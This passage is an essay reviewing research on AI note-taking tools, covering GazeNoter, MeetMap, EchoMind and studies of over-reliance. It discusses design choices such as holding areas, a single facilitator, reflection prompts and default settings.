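In medicine, expanding notes from the conversation could lose important concerns that the doctor didn't say aloud. If the Toronto doctor who didn't tell a patient everything about a lump had typed "lump, worrying" and the AI had expanded it, the note might have contained only the gentler version the patient heard. A tool that expands notes should therefore keep the original words beside the new ones and leave some notes unexpanded.

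### Choosing and arranging the pieces

In other designs, the AI writes small pieces of text, and the person chooses which to use. With GazeNoter, a listener wears augmented-reality glasses and touches a ring to see keywords from the speaker's latest sentence. She selects words by looking at them, and the AI offers three sentences that might express what she wants to record. She can also ask for related words the speaker didn't use, which gives her some way to note her own ideas.

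Tsai and colleagues tested the system with people listening to speeches and people talking while walking, and reported less distraction and mental load than with the other methods they tried. The text stays hidden until the listener wants it, which probably helps. But she still has to read and compare sentences while someone is speaking. She may also settle for a sentence that is only close to her own thought, because it's already written.

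*MeetMap* (Chen, Yap and colleagues, 2025), which shares some researchers with the Michigan lecture experiment, tested whether people in online meetings benefit from arranging the AI's text themselves. GPT-4 writes one or more short summaries after each speaking turn, or after about 50 words of a longer one, and labels each summary as a question, an idea, or an argument for or against an idea.

The summaries first appear in a panel beside a shared canvas. In the version called Human-Map, a summary stays there until somebody deletes it or drags it onto the canvas, where people draw links between related points. In AI-Map, the AI waits until the topic changes, then moves the summaries onto the canvas as a small linked map that people can edit.

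Ten pairs of strangers from the University of Michigan used both versions and a more ordinary setup, which had a live Otter.ai transcript, a new AI summary about every three minutes, and a shared Google document for their own notes. With each of the three, they held two seven-minute discussions on a campus question, such as whether to check attendance, and took a three-minute break after each one to recap. The researchers recorded what people did on screen, surveyed them about the tools and their workload, and interviewed them.

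People said both maps reflected their decisions more accurately than the shared document and did more to help them agree. They also found it easier to keep up with the discussion when using the maps, although the evidence for AI-Map is unclear. Chen and colleagues treat the difference between AI-Map and the document as significant but print a p-value of 0.46, which may be a misprint for 0.046. If 0.46 is correct, the difference could easily be due to chance.

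People made the most additions and changes with Human-Map and the fewest with the shared document, without reporting a higher workload. But these counts don't show how hard people were thinking, because dragging a ready-made summary takes less effort than typing a note. The ordinary arrangement was also a fairly weak comparison. It spread the material across three windows and, as the researchers acknowledge, gave people little reason to take notes.

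The comparison between the two maps is more useful. Twelve of the 20 people preferred the greater mental effort of Human-Map, and 14 said that making the map helped them understand the discussion and recall it more easily. Five said recall was harder with AI-Map. But people also valued AI-Map's finished structure for reviewing the meeting afterwards. This suggests letting people arrange the main points while they talk and having the AI produce a tidy version later, though the study didn't test that combination. It also didn't test memory, so people may have mistaken the effort of arranging for learning.

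Six people also said they were more critical of the AI's mistakes in Human-Map, because they felt responsible for the result. With AI-Map, only two pointed out inaccurate summaries, and one said, "I don't mind some errors." Leaving work with people may therefore get them to check more, but they check during the conversation, which brings back some of the editing pressure that delayed text removes.

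### What a holding area can do

A holding area separates what the AI has written from what people have decided to keep. If the AI writes "Tuesday" by mistake, the error stays out of the notes unless someone moves that line into them. The Michigan lecture tool had a similar panel.

But new text in the holding area still appears beside the conversation, where people can read it and may feel they should sort it. A designer could keep the panel closed until a pause, though 18 of the 20 MeetMap users thought the immediate summaries made it possible to take notes in real time. People who prefer to arrange points while they are fresh would have to open the panel themselves.

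People also need to know what the AI will do with the text. One person using AI-Map hesitated to add or change anything during the discussion because they didn't know which summaries the AI would move next. A holding area probably works best when only people can move text out of it.

If the tool deletes unused text when the meeting ends, people may lose a decision that nobody had time to move into the notes. If it adds all the text to the notes, people have less reason to choose what to keep. Keeping the unused text in a separate, clearly labelled list would avoid both problems.

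### One person tending the map

Sharing the work can cause trouble too. In seven of the ten MeetMap groups, people edited the map without discussing their changes, and one person called the result "a bit chaotic". *EchoMind* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave the controls to one participant instead.

EchoMind turns a group's discussion into a branching map of issues and possible answers, which everyone sees on a large screen. The participant acting as facilitator selects the issue the group is discussing, and the AI adds text only near that issue. Once a person edits one of the AI's answers, the AI stops changing it. The researchers added these limits after an earlier trial in which a hidden person drew the maps and participants wasted effort looking for what had changed.

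Four teams of four students spent half an hour identifying problems that older people face and another half-hour designing products to solve them. Each team used EchoMind in one session and, in the other, a document to which an AI added key points. Two teams started with EchoMind and two with the document.

| Average per session | AI document | EchoMind |
|---|---|---|
| Characters the facilitator added or deleted | 624.5 | 146.5 |
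| Changes to the structure | 17 | 13.75 |
| Attempts to guide the discussion | 8.75 | 10.25 |
| New issues raised | 6 | 8.75 |
| References back to earlier remarks | 1.25 | 4 |

Participants also rated the EchoMind discussions as deeper, better organised and clearer in direction. The facilitator seems to have spent less effort rewriting and slightly more guiding the group. But ratings of distraction did not differ significantly, and four teams are too few to give much confidence in the averages. The two researchers who counted the guiding remarks, new issues and references could sometimes tell from the transcript which tool the team had used.

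The results also suggest that the facilitator should remain responsible for judging when the group is moving to another issue, and to which one. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict these changes, only 14 of its 50 predictions were correct, and it missed 10 of the 24 real changes. Chen and colleagues think this is because groups often move on for reasons nobody says aloud, such as a shared sense that they have covered enough. The AI did much better at summarising what people said about an issue, capturing 49 of 52 key points in a sample.

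The facilitator has less attention for contributing to the discussion. Chen and colleagues' MeetMap paper also cites early research in which having one person document a meeting made the others engage less with its content. The EchoMind teams avoided some of these problems by talking about the map. When a facilitator added or changed an issue before moving to it, the group usually discussed the change first. But nobody measured how well the facilitators followed the discussion compared with their teammates. Teams that meet often could take turns facilitating.

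### Should the tool make people stop and think?

If people accept AI text too readily, the tool could make them reflect first. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) cites earlier research in which interfaces designed to make people think reduced over-reliance on AI advice, but often made the tools less pleasant or harder to use.

Welzel and Vincent's own experiment shows why reflection might be useful. They had 47 people read a short story and complete two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The AI suggested either a complete answer to a question about a character's decision or an outline for rewriting the final scene.

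On the first task, people's answers shared about 12.8% of their distinct words with the AI's answer if they had seen it and 10.4% if they had not. On the other task, which used an outline, the difference was much smaller and could easily have been chance. A full answer may influence people's wording more than an outline does, but differences between the tasks could also explain the result. Sharing more words with the AI also doesn't show that people thought less or wrote worse.

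Next, the researchers built an editor with bars that show how closely a writer's text resembles any AI text they consulted. Four students tried it. One worked to bring the bars down, while another noticed, "I could rely more on it." The bars made people more aware of what they were using, but the trial was very small and didn't test whether their writing or understanding improved.

Such feedback suits writing better than conversation, because a writer can stop and think. *Exploring the Potential of AI to Augment Thinking Within and In-between Meetings* (Rayan and Dow, 2026) describes two experiments with prompts during live brainstorming. In the first, human facilitators played the part of an AI and sent text prompts to participants as they talked. Participants missed nearly half of the prompts and often ignored those that came too early or too late.

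In the second experiment, an AI sent pairs of people a prompt every minute, with a chime. These pairs came up with ideas on a wider range of topics than pairs without prompts, but they didn't produce significantly more ideas. Some prompts helped them get started, and others interrupted their train of thought. These prompts encouraged people to think about the discussion. A prompt to check AI notes would probably be more disruptive, because it would draw their attention away from the discussion.

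A pop-up asking "Are you sure this is right?" therefore seems a bad idea while people are talking. Requiring someone to mark a moment or drag a line into the notes is a gentler form of friction because the person can choose when to do it. The tool could also save its questions for the end, such as asking the engineer what she thinks the group decided before showing her its own version. If the two differ, she has a reason to check, and she hasn't had to read anything during the discussion. This would take a minute or two, and people would soon click through it if it appeared after every routine meeting.

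### When people would rather have it done for them

The strongest objection to all these designs is that people may just want finished notes. They are adults with limited time, and it is presumptuous for a designer to give them extra work because it might be good for them.

People don't always prefer the easiest tool. Most of the MeetMap users preferred Human-Map's greater mental engagement, and nearly all the NoTeeline users preferred notes based on their own words. Both groups were small and knew that researchers were studying them, so they may have been more willing to make an effort than they would be on a busy workday. Easy help may also save less time and effort than people expect. In Welzel and Vincent's experiment, AI suggestions didn't significantly reduce the time people took or the workload they reported.

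The default should leave some of the note-taking to the person, even if that is less convenient, when their task is to learn or decide and they can't easily see what they lose by handing it over. A lecture tool could start with short summaries that students work into their own notes and offer the full structured version afterwards. Students who find that too slow could switch to the full version with one click. For a routine update, there is little reason to withhold the finished notes.

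The argument is also stronger when skipping the work could harm somebody else. A student who doesn't take notes mostly harms himself, but a family may suffer if a social worker signs an assessment she hasn't thought about. Her employer can reasonably require her to write the assessment herself while the AI drafts the list of who attended and what they said.

The person whose attention is affected should usually decide which parts of note-taking to keep. A teacher might reasonably ask a class to make their own notes if doing so is part of the exercise, but students who can't write quickly, or can't write and listen at the same time, should be able to get full notes without explaining why to the class. A meeting's organiser can choose how the group keeps its shared record, but shouldn't force everyone to help maintain it.

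Software companies choose the default before any of these people see the tool, and a tool that seems effortless is easier to sell. Schools and employers that buy the tool should therefore ask to set the default themselves. They should also keep people's marks and edits private. If a manager can count how often the engineer presses her button, she may start pressing it to look attentive. Welzel and Vincent similarly don't want institutions to use their similarity bars to enforce rules.
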